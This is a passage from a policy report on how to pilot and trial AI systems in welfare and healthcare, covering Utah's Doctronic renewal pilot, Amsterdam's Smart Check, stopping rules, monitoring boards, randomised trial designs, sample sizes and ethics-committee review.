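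Nolla's smaller numbers are reasonable if the worst likely result is a rash. Doctronic's list of nearly 200 medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and mistakes with these can cause serious bleeding or a stroke. If doctors review 250 patients, they would see little more than one per medicine on average, and might see none who took the rarer ones. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a stricter plan, in which clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed agreement requires them to review only 250 patients in total, though the state can amend it.

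The last stage could miss many serious mistakes. If the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and makes ten serious mistakes, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%. Doctronic also plans automatic monitoring and lets pharmacists refer any renewal to a doctor, which should catch some of the mistakes the sample misses.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a minimum rate for moving to the next stage, so the company could argue for moving on with 99% agreement or with 90%. The physicians also see the AI's decision before making their own, and may agree with it more readily than if they had started from the patient's answers. Amsterdam's enforcement officers were in the same position. Doctronic could measure this effect by giving some cases to doctors who cannot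 see the AI's decision.

Utah's patients have one clear advantage over Amsterdam's welfare applicants, because they choose to use the service. Doctronic must tell them they are dealing with an AI, obtain their consent and let them ask for a physician at any point. Amsterdam did better on fairness, because it measured errors in different groups of applicants before its pilot and again during it. The Doctronic agreement includes no benchmark for errors in different groups of patients.

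### The dispute with Utah's doctors

In March, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reported that critics of the Doctronic pilot were already worried about "autonomous medical practice". In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They also argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

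The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a physician approved every renewal. It adds that officials could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and invites the board to examine the data with them.

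This is a good answer for the first stage, when patients get at least as much medical attention as the rules normally require. It doesn't answer the board's main objection, which concerns renewals without a doctor's assessment, the purpose of the third stage. The state's promise to act on missed benchmarks is also hard to rely on, because the agreement contains no figures for them. The board could have asked for figures if the state had consulted it in 2025.

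Utah's early results are encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, the company's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients.

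### A stopping rule for the second check

The benefits agency wrongly holds 3.5% of applications, so a pilot with 1,000 applicants should produce about 35 wrongful holds if the second check makes no difference. The number could rise if caseworkers come to rely on the check. It will also vary by chance, so the agency needs to know how large a rise should concern it.

The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.035 × 0.965, or about 5.8. Two standard deviations above 35 is 46.6, so the agency could set its alarm at 47 wrongful holds. If the rate of wrongful holds has not changed, a group of 1,000 will set off the alarm only about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the agency should expect 70 wrongful holds, and the alarm is almost certain to sound.

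The same method doesn't work for the first 100 applicants. The agency should expect 3.5 wrongful holds, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the alarm would be set at eight wrongful holds. If seven people have their payments wrongly held, the rate may have doubled, but seven or more would also occur by chance about 6% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. If the rate has doubled, the alarm will miss it about 60% of the time.

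For those first 100 applicants, the agency should rely on people rather than statistics. The AI will hold about seven files, and at 20 minutes each, a senior caseworker can reread them all the same day in a little over two hours. This review serves the same purpose as the physician's approval in Utah.

If the pilot continues, the agency will check the count many times, and each check could set off a false alarm. Over ten groups of 1,000 applicants, an alarm set at 47 has about a 25% chance of going off at least once when nothing is wrong. The agency could raise the threshold to 53, three standard deviations above the expected count, but it would then be slower to notice a moderate problem.

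| True rate of wrongful holds | Chance that 1,000 applicants set off an alarm at 47 | Chance with an alarm at 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (no change) | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5.25% (half as many again) | 80% | 49% |
| 7% (double) | More than 99% | 99% |

The lower alarm threshold is better for this pilot. After a false alarm, the agency goes back to its old procedure for a week or two while somebody reads the files. If the alarm misses a real problem, more families go without money they are owed. The choice would be harder in a hospital, where switching off a useful warning system could lead to deaths.

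The pilot needs a cap on applications because an alarm is of little use if the information arrives late. The agency receives about 10,000 applications a month, or 1,000 every three days. If it takes six weeks to establish that a hold was wrong, another 14,000 applications will have gone through before the agency has the results for the first 1,000. The agency could apply the check to 1,000 applications, stop, reread the 70 or so held files, and continue only if fewer than 47 were wrongly held.

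The agency should also stop the pilot if the check isn't helping. If the check halves wrongful holds, as the vendor hopes, 1,000 applications should produce about 17 or 18 of them, and rarely more than 26. A count of 30 would be well below the alarm for harm, but it would be a good reason to doubt that the check works as well as the vendor hopes. A check that does nothing would still have about a 7% chance of producing 26 or fewer wrongful holds, so one good result would not prove that the check works.

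Some events should pause the pilot the first time they happen. These could include an applicant facing eviction because of a hold the check had confirmed, a payment that misses the legal deadline, or files that disappear between the two systems. The event may turn out to be unrelated to the check, but the agency can find that out in a day or two.

A simple count of the people the model flagged would also have helped Amsterdam, and the city could have made it without waiting for investigators' findings. At the caseworkers' usual rate of about 7%, the first 400 applications should have produced about 28 flags, and an alarm set two standard deviations higher would have gone off at 39. If the model was flagging twice as many people as caseworkers did, the city would almost certainly have found out within the first quarter of the pilot.

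Complaints are a poor substitute for counting. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, reports 301 complaints in three years about how welfare staff treated people. Since 2020 staff had recorded the word "discrimination" in only four. The city did not sort these complaints by type, so the real number of discrimination complaints was probably higher, but they would still have been a slow way to detect a biased model. People often do not know that a model flagged them, let alone that it flags others less often.

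### Monitoring boards

The people who run a pilot usually want it to succeed, so they may not be the best judges of whether a warning sign justifies stopping it. Large drug trials often deal with this through a data monitoring board, a small group independent of the researchers and the sponsor. It normally includes a statistician and doctors who know the disease. At agreed times, the board sees the results for each arm of the trial, which the researchers usually do not see. It then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

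Hiding the results from the researchers prevents them from acting on an early lead, which is often due to luck. A doctor who heard that the new drug was ahead after 50 patients might steer her sickest patients towards it, or stop enrolling people altogether.

Boards also use stopping rules that account for repeated checking. If a board looked at the accumulating results five times and stopped whenever the difference passed about two standard deviations, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally effective treatments about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single look. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule would stop the trial at the first of five looks only if the difference passed about 4.6 standard deviations, with the threshold falling to about 2.0 by the last look. Boards often accept weaker evidence when the new treatment seems to be causing harm, since patients should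 not have to keep taking it until the harm is proven.

For the second check, the board could consist of a statistician, a lawyer who represents benefit claimants and someone who has lived on benefits. None of them should work for the vendor or answer to the managers who hope to save money. The statistician would judge whether 47 wrongful holds could be due to chance, and the lawyer and former claimant might notice that most of the 47 are self-employed people. The board would need the files as well as a summary. In Utah, the state office relies largely on monthly reports that Doctronic writes about its own product, with excerpts from a random sample of cases.

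A two-week pilot with 100 applicants would need only one independent person who reads every held file and can reach the agency's director, rather than a full board.

Monitoring boards usually only advise, and the sponsor decides. That works in medicine partly because a company that ignored its board would have trouble with regulators and journals. A benefits agency faces less such pressure, as Robodebt showed. The agency could promise in the trial's plan that an alarm pauses the check automatically and that the pilot restarts only if the board agrees in writing. To continue without that agreement, managers would have to break a public commitment, which is harder than putting off a decision.

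The agency should keep the caseworkers who used to read held files available until the pilot is over, so that they can take the work back if the agency stops the check. If they have moved to other jobs, stopping the check will leave a backlog, and managers will have a good excuse to keep it running.

### Changing the system during a trial

AI systems change more often than drugs. A vendor may fix a fault, retrain the model on new cases or switch to a newer language model from another company, sometimes without telling the customer. Evidence about the old version is then less reliable for judging the new one.

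Suppose the vendor updates the second check after 600 of the 1,000 applications. Under the old version there were 21 wrongful holds, the usual 3.5%. Under the new version there are 24 among the remaining 400, or 6%. The total is 45, so the alarm set at 47 does not go off. But at the usual rate, 400 applications would produce about 14 wrongful holds, and 24 is 2.7 standard deviations above that. The agency would have noticed the problem if it had counted the two versions separately.

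The simplest solution is to freeze the system for the length of the pilot. This is practical for three days or three months, but not always for a year, and nobody should leave a dangerous fault in place to keep the data consistent. If the vendor must change the system, the agency can first run the new version in a shadow test beside the old one. If the two versions disagree on only two of 500 held files, a caseworker can read those two files and the pilot can probably continue. If they disagree on 60, the agency should treat the new version as a new system, restart the count and go back to rereading every held file.

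In Smart Check, reweighting the model was an update, and the approval process continued partly because the updated model looked fair on the available data. Once the model was live, its errors fell on different people. Raising the threshold from 0.56 during the pilot, even if sensible, would have been another update and would have made the results from before and after hard to combine.

Doctronic's plan allows the company to regularly update its safety settings and feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, which could make the system safer. But the agreement doesn't require the company to return to an earlier stage of review after a major change, so a version that no physician has checked in advance could start renewing prescriptions in the third stage. The state can demand further safeguards at any time, and it would be sensible to add this requirement.

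### Repairing the harm

Stopping a pilot protects later applicants but does not help people already harmed. Before the pilot starts, an agency should decide how it will repair any harm, while it can still set money aside and no one has a reason to understate the damage.

The agency should keep a record of every file the safeguard examined, which version it used and what the caseworker did next. If the pilot stops, staff can first use the record to find the people affected, then reopen every decision in those files without waiting for anyone to appeal.

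Suppose the pilot stops at 47 wrongful holds. About 35 would have happened anyway, so the trial probably caused about 12. Nobody can tell which 12, because the families' files look the same, so the agency should compensate all 47. It owes all of them their back payments in any case. If each family waited six weeks and the agency paid $50 for each week of delay, compensation would add only $14,100.

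A flat payment is quick because nobody has to prove a loss. Some people will have lost much more than $300, for example through late fees, loan interest or an eviction, and they should be able to claim the rest. Robodebt's victims waited years for class actions to settle similar questions.

Applicants also need a way to challenge the agency's view of who was harmed. If the agency reopens a file and still thinks the hold was right, it should send the applicant a letter explaining why and allow an appeal to someone outside the pilot. The time limit for appealing should run from the date of that letter, so that a family does not lose its case because it did not know about the check and missed the original deadline.

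The Doctronic agreement preserves patients' right to sue the company and requires the company to report complaints and any harm it learns about. But it does not set up a compensation fund or a quick way to claim. A patient who suffers a stroke may find a lawyer, but one who pays for an extra doctor's visit because the AI renewed the wrong medicine probably won't. Warning patients who are still at risk is more urgent than compensation. If the company discovers that its software has been missing a dangerous drug interaction, it needs to contact every patient who might be taking that combination, preferably on the same day.

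The second check can also make mistakes in the applicant's favour. If it releases a payment to someone not entitled to it, the agency may later demand the money back, leaving a family that made an honest mistake on a form with a debt because of the trial. The agency could cancel such debts unless the applicant lied. Amsterdam has taken a smaller step by shortening the repayment period for unintentional welfare debts.

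The agency must correct its own records too. A wrongful hold can leave a note on the applicant's file saying they were once under suspicion, and a caseworker may read it two years later. The vendor should train later versions of the check only on the corrected records.

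## Randomising people to go without a safeguard

A limited pilot can reveal serious problems, but it is a weak test of whether a safeguard works, because wrongful holds also rise and fall for other reasons. To measure the second check's effect, the agency has to compare applicants who get it with similar applicants who don't. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the two groups alike.

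The agency needs a good reason to withhold the second check from some applicants. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who miss a possible cure if they don't get the new drug, these applicants stay exposed to mistakes that the agency already knows its AI makes. If the check halves wrongful holds, about 23 of every 1,300 applicants without it will wait for money that the check would have released.

### Equipoise

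The usual justification for randomising people is equipoise. J-PAL's *Ethical conduct of randomized evaluations* quotes the standard definition, given by the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman in 1987, as "genuine uncertainty within the expert community" about which treatment is better. This is often called clinical equipoise. A doctor may have a hunch about the answer and still enrol patients, as long as informed colleagues disagree. MacKay adds that the experts do not have to be evenly divided, and that it is enough for a minority to have good reasons to doubt the majority's view. The researchers should stop the trial once its results would convince the doubters.

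MacKay's version for government programs, policy equipoise, is more demanding. Experts must be uncertain both about which arm of the trial is better and about whether either arm is worse than the best policy the government could provide. That policy must rest on good evidence, respect people's rights and be one the government can afford without neglecting its other duties.

The extra condition could rule out a trial of the second check. Suppose there is good evidence that a caseworker who rereads a held file catches most wrongful holds. At 20 minutes each, rereading all 700 files would take about 233 hours a month, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. If the agency can afford that, and experts expect rereading to protect people better than the AI alone or the AI with an unproven check, it should not assign anyone to either of those, even though nobody knows which of the two is better.

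MacKay judges an agency by what it has the authority and money to do. He discusses a trial in Nairobi in which World Bank researchers worked with the city's water company to look for ways to get more customers to pay. They randomly assigned some households in poor neighbourhoods to receive disconnection notices, and the company cut off those that still did not pay. Critics objected that people are entitled to water whether or not they can pay for it. MacKay thinks the answer to this objection depends largely on whether the company could have afforded to supply everyone without disconnections, and the researchers argued that it could not.

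This is a sensible test, but an agency can abuse it. A manager who has cut the budget for reviewing held files can truthfully say there is no money to reread them. A committee should therefore ask who set the budget and whether the agency could change it.

### The argument against a control group

An opponent of randomising could set out the case like this:

1. The safeguard prevents harmful errors.
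2. The agency could give it to everyone.
3. The agency owes people any protection it can reasonably provide.
4. A trial withholds this protection from some people in order to learn something.
5. The trial therefore wrongs the people who go without.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, and sometimes they are. When Michigan rechecked fraud findings that its software had made alone, it reversed 93% of them. After that, nobody could reasonably doubt that a recheck helped, so denying some people a recheck for an experiment would have been indefensible.

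The duty to provide a safeguard is clearest when the law requires it. J-PAL tells researchers not to deny participants anything they would otherwise be entitled to. If a statute gives applicants a right to human review, a trial cannot take it away from half of them. Applicants have no legal right to a vendor's program that the agency has never used, but those who are eligible do have a right to the correct payment.

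Whether the other premises hold depends on the facts of each case. An agency with too few caseworkers cannot reread every file, and one that needs six months to install new software will leave some offices waiting whether or not anybody studies them.

The claim that the safeguard prevents harm often gets the least scrutiny, because an extra warning or human check seems unlikely to do damage. This may partly explain the A/B illusion, in which people accept an untested practice but object to a trial of it. The evidence that extra warnings and checks help is weaker than most people would expect.

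### Alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and causes no symptoms, and hospitals record fewer than half of cases. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain have added electronic alerts to help doctors notice it.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested these alerts on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Software detected the injury from routine blood tests and randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. For one group, a warning appeared whenever a doctor or another clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the other, the software logged the warning but did not display it.

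Two ethics committees approved the trial as minimal risk and waived consent. Perry Wilson, the kidney specialist who led the trial, explained why in The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021). The alert only pointed out information already in the record, so the researchers assumed it could hardly hurt anyone. They also could not tell patients in the comparison group about their kidney injury and then ask them to keep it from their doctors.

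The alerts brought no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of those with alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 deaths).

The extra deaths may still have been due to chance. The researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes a false pattern easier to find. But if the alerts had no effect, a gap this large would appear in only about three trials in 1,000. The death rate without alerts was also the same as the rate at those hospitals two years earlier, so the comparison group had not been unusually lucky. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the increase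 in the risk of death fell from 82% to 58%.

The researchers reviewed every death at the two hospitals and checked whether doctors had given too much fluid or were overwhelmed by other alerts, but they found no cause for the difference. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". That conclusion is too strong, since they also say the results should only be a starting point for further research. But the trial gives hospitals good reason to doubt that alerts are harmless.

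A monitoring board reviewed the trial four times and did not stop it. The board saw the results for all the hospitals combined, and its formal interim analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals had joined. Wilson told the journalist Coons that his trials now start at teaching hospitals, with a safety analysis halfway through recruitment before other hospitals join, and that those hospitals get a safety analysis of their own. The benefits agency could do the same with its offices, starting where experienced staff are most likely to notice a problem.

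Other studies of kidney alerts have been somewhat more reassuring about deaths, but few show that patients do better. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did not recover better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injuries worsened in fewer patients.

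The details of an alert may matter a great deal. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), Wilson later tested alerts in more than 5,000 patients taking medicines that can damage the kidneys. Doctors stopped more of these medicines, and one subgroup of patients did better.

If the two non-teaching hospitals had switched on the original alert for everybody, they would have had no comparison group, and probably nobody would have suspected the alert. Wilson finds it strange that a hospital can use an alert with hardly any oversight but might not be allowed to study it properly.

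### Human overseers and a biased AI

Human review may also do less good than people expect. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an online experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to test whether people who can overrule an AI prevent it from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They did timed sums, to show how well they would perform in a job, and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

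The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 chose without AI. A second group of 474 had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

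How the researchers paid participants may explain some of this. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. Following the biased hiring AI could therefore increase their earnings, because it was right about 91% of the time in tests, compared with 85% for the fair one. But real recruiters have similar incentives. In interviews and workshops after the experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

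The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). An agency that wants to test human review therefore cannot assume that people who go without it are worse off. But they may still lose something, because caseworkers who know their own office's mistakes might do better than participants in an online experiment.

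In the experiment, the AI never decided alone, but its preferred applicant in each pair was known. Researchers can use such records to work out what an unsupervised AI would have chosen. The benefits agency could do the same for much of its second check. If the AI holds a file and the check releases it, the agency knows that the file would otherwise have stayed on hold. A shadow test can provide this information without leaving anyone unprotected. The agency needs a control group mainly to find out how the check changes caseworkers' behaviour, such as whether they read held files less carefully.

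### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors and often work without a specialist to consult. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark if the clinician may want to look at something, and a red warning for a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing.

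Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it silently for the others. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

An ethics committee at Amref Health Africa approved the study. It required no consent beyond the clinics' general form, because Penda was introducing the tool in phases anyway and patients' care would have been the same without the research. The researchers left out the 22% of eligible visits in which patients had not agreed to that form.

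Doctors graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left nearly as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Those with the warnings did better after Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with colleagues. So the study measured the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. OpenAI paid for the study and employed some of the researchers.

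A stricter trial began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The Amref committee also approved this trial. This time, patients gave written consent after hearing that clinicians would use an AI tool, and only 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients declined. An independent monitoring board first reviewed safety after 1,000 patients.

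Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

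The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant, but leaves out that the raw count was slightly higher with the AI.

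An expert panel again rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. AI Consult therefore seems to improve what clinicians write and decide, but nobody knows whether it makes patients healthier. That uncertainty justified the second trial. Fewer errors in the notes would be a weak reason to say that patients in the comparison group missed out on something they were owed.

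Only the Joint Research Centre's experiment tested a safeguard against an AI's mistakes, and nobody's real job or loan depended on it. The kidney alert applied a fixed rule to blood tests to catch doctors' oversights. AI Consult is an AI aid for people who would otherwise decide by themselves, and so is the risk score for child protection workers that the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested in a randomised trial.

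Evidence about aids is relevant to the second check, because both depend on staff reading a message and responding sensibly. But there is more reason to expect the second check to help, because it has to improve on an AI whose holds are wrong half the time, whereas an aid has to improve on a trained person's judgement. This makes it harder to claim equipoise about the second check. If the shadow test goes well, the remaining doubt will be about delays and caseworkers' habits, and the agency should be able to explain why that doubt is serious.

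### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose the agency wants to find out whether the check cuts wrongful holds from 3.5% of applicants to 1.75%. It will accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that does not exist. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of applicants needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

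where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. With 0.035 and 0.0175, the part in square brackets is 0.051 and the squared difference is 0.000306. The agency therefore needs about 1,300 applicants in each group, or 2,600 altogether, which is about eight days' worth.

Detecting a smaller effect takes a much larger trial because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a cut of a quarter, from 3.5% to about 2.6%, the agency would need about 6,100 applicants in each group.

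The agency could make the trial smaller by randomising files only after the AI has held them. Half of these holds are wrong, and the check should reduce that to a quarter. Fewer than 60 held files in each group would be enough to detect such a large difference. This design would miss any change in how caseworkers treat the other 93% of applications.

A trial that is too small is unethical even if each participant faces little risk. J-PAL points out that a study whose results are not credible has no benefit to weigh against the burden on its participants. Even if the check halved wrongful holds, the agency would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect with 300 applicants in each group. It would probably conclude that the check had failed, and might drop a safeguard that could spare 175 people a month from a wrongful hold.

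A positive result from such a small trial would be misleading too. The gap between the groups would have to be about 2.6 percentage points to be statistically significant, but the true effect is only 1.75. A positive result would therefore overestimate the benefit by nearly half, and the agency might then pay too much for the check or cut back on human review.

Small trials can be justified in some cases. A pilot with 100 applicants can check whether letters go out on time, provided nobody presents it as a test of effectiveness. Researchers can also plan several small trials from the start and combine their results. But an agency that runs one small trial and hopes somebody else will run more later is asking applicants to take a risk for very little evidence.

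The Penda trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. This was an ambitious target for a tool that comments on notes, since many patients recover or get worse for reasons unrelated to their clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers decided not to extend theirs. The trial was still useful because it showed that a large benefit is unlikely, but it could not show whether there is a small one.

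An ethics committee should ask what the smallest worthwhile improvement would be and whether the trial could detect it. Vendors tend to hope for large effects, and a trial designed to detect those will be too small if the real effect is modest. A trial can also be too big. If the agency put 5,000 applicants in each group when it needed 1,300, the extra 3,700 applicants without the check would include about 65 people whose wrongful holds the check could have prevented.

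### Fairer comparisons

When there is good reason to think a safeguard works, researchers can often avoid having a group that never gets it. The alternative trial designs usually provide weaker evidence or need more people.

One option is a staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, in which every office gets the safeguard, but in random order. VITAL-MD, the Korean trial of cardiac arrest alerts, used this design, as did a British trial of kidney alerts that Wilson and colleagues describe. The British trial covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths.

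The main weakness of a staggered trial is that offices without the safeguard are mostly observed early and those with it mostly late. If the government simplifies the application form halfway through, wrongful holds may fall because of the new form rather than the safeguard. Statisticians can deal with this by comparing offices within the same month, but they need more data and have to make assumptions about how the offices differ. Once every office has the safeguard, none is left for comparison, so slow effects such as caseworkers' growing reliance on it are hard to measure.

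A staggered start can also leave more people unprotected than an ordinary trial. Suppose an agency has ten offices that each receive 1,000 applications a month, and it introduces the check at one office a month. If the check works, it could have prevented about 790 wrongful holds at the offices still waiting for it. A trial with 2,600 applicants might show in two months whether the check works, and the agency could then introduce it at every office at once. About 330 preventable holds would occur during those two months, including those among applicants outside the trial.

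If the agency needs ten months to install the check anyway, randomising the order leaves applicants no worse off. MacKay gives the example of Mexico, which used random assignment when it introduced its Progresa cash payments in 1998. But he argues that nobody should have to wait for the best available policy just so that researchers can run a trial. A committee should therefore ask whether the agency could install the check faster.

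Another way to avoid leaving people unprotected is to compare two safeguards. The agency could send half the held files to the second check and half to a caseworker who rereads them. This is a good choice when everyone agrees that the AI should not act alone, but it cannot measure how much better either safeguard is than none. Two good safeguards also tend to produce similar results. If the check left 1.75% of applicants with wrongful holds and the caseworker 1.25%, the agency would need about 9,300 applicants in each group to detect the difference.

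Sometimes it makes more sense to randomise staff or offices than individual applicants, a design known as a cluster trial. Caseworkers who use the check on some files may change how they read all the others, which would make the two groups of applicants more alike. This was a possible problem in the kidney trial, where the same doctors treated patients with and without alerts, although the researchers found no sign that it affected the results. At Penda, each clinician either had AI Consult or did not, but colleagues could still exchange ideas. A configuration error also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool for a while.

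Cluster trials need more people because applicants who share a caseworker tend to have similar outcomes. A second applicant with the same caseworker therefore adds less information than an applicant with a different caseworker, so researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.0056.

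With the same figures, the agency would need 1,950 applicants per group if it randomised caseworkers, which is about 22 caseworkers per group. If it randomised whole offices of 1,000 applicants each, with the same ρ, it would need about 8,600 applicants per group. That would take nine offices with the check and nine without, but the agency has only ten. Randomising caseworkers is therefore the best way for this agency to find out whether they come to rely too much on the check.

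It is fairest to leave some people without a safeguard when there is not enough of it for everyone. Suppose caseworkers have time to reread only 140 of the 700 files the AI holds each month. If a lottery picks the 140, every applicant has the same one-in-five chance of a reread. The agency still helps as many people as it can, and it can compare the applicants who were picked with the rest.

MacKay accepts such lotteries if the shortage is genuine, nobody gets worse treatment than under the existing policy, and the people in the lottery have equally strong claims. Everyone eligible should also have a fair chance, so the agency could not limit the lottery to the offices nearest the economist's university.

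Applicants facing eviction have a stronger claim, so caseworkers should reread their files first and draw lots only for the remaining places. The trial would then provide little evidence about the most urgent cases. If the lottery selects one file for every four it leaves out, the agency also needs about 56% more files in total to estimate the effect as precisely as it would with two equal groups.

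A shortage of caseworkers does not justify a lottery for the second check, because software does the check and, once installed, can read 700 files almost as easily as 140. If the vendor charges for each file, the agency should show that it cannot pay for them all before it tells applicants that they lost the draw.

### Helping the control group

In the benefits trial, the agency can protect most of the control group while it measures the results. To count wrongful holds, it needs somebody to reread the held files in both groups. Once a caseworker records that a hold was wrong, the agency has the result it needs and should pay the applicant that day.

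If the caseworkers reread each file within a week of the hold, the 46 or so people wrongly held in the control group will wait about a week, rather than the six weeks they might have waited without the trial. The agency would lose some information about how long holds normally last, but it can get that from its old records. The control group would be better off than applicants outside the trial, who would get neither the second check nor the rereading.

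The benefits agency can do this by having its caseworkers reread held files. With 1,300 applicants in each group, they would have to reread about 180 files, which would take about 60 hours. A hospital usually cannot do this, because by the time reviewers find that a patient's kidney injury went unnoticed, the damage may be permanent.

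## Who should review, and with what powers

A trial plan can promise that caseworkers will reread every held file within a week, but the agency that made the promise may break it when money or time runs short. Somebody else has to check the plan and watch the trial. Several kinds of body could do this, and four tests help to compare them:

- Independence: can the reviewers refuse a trial without losing money, a job or a customer?
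- Competence: do they understand the software, the statistics and the decision itself, such as how benefit payments work?
- Voice: do decision subjects have a say?
- Power: can the reviewers stop a trial that is already running?

### Ethics committees

American ethics committees are fairly independent. Under the Common Rule, at least one member must have no tie to the institution, and its officials cannot go ahead with a study the committee has refused. But most members usually work for the university or hospital that wants the grant.

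Committees can also suspend a study if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. But they have to know about the harm first, and they do most of their work before a study starts. WHO reports that committees often neglect continuing review, the checks they should make during a study, because they lack the resources. This is a bigger problem for AI research because bias and other faults may not appear until late in the study.

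Even a committee that follows the American rules may review a trial too rarely. The Common Rule requires continuing review only once a year for most studies that go to the full board, and since 2019 it has generally required none for minimal-risk studies. If the benefits agency used the second check on every held file and the check doubled wrongful holds, the agency would wrongly hold payments to another 4,200 people between annual reviews.

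A case in WHO's report shows what a committee can overlook. Researchers wanted to train an AI on 25,000 microscope images of bacteria and fungi to help diagnose infections. The committee asked how the team would keep the tool out of clinical decisions during the research, and what safety standards would apply later. WHO suggests the committee could also have asked whether the tool would work for all patients, and how staff could avoid trusting it too much.

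Many committee members are volunteers with little time, and WHO found that committees often have no training on AI and no money for outside experts. With too many studies to review, they may treat review as a formality. They also depend on researchers to tell them about known problems, such as a model's error rate.

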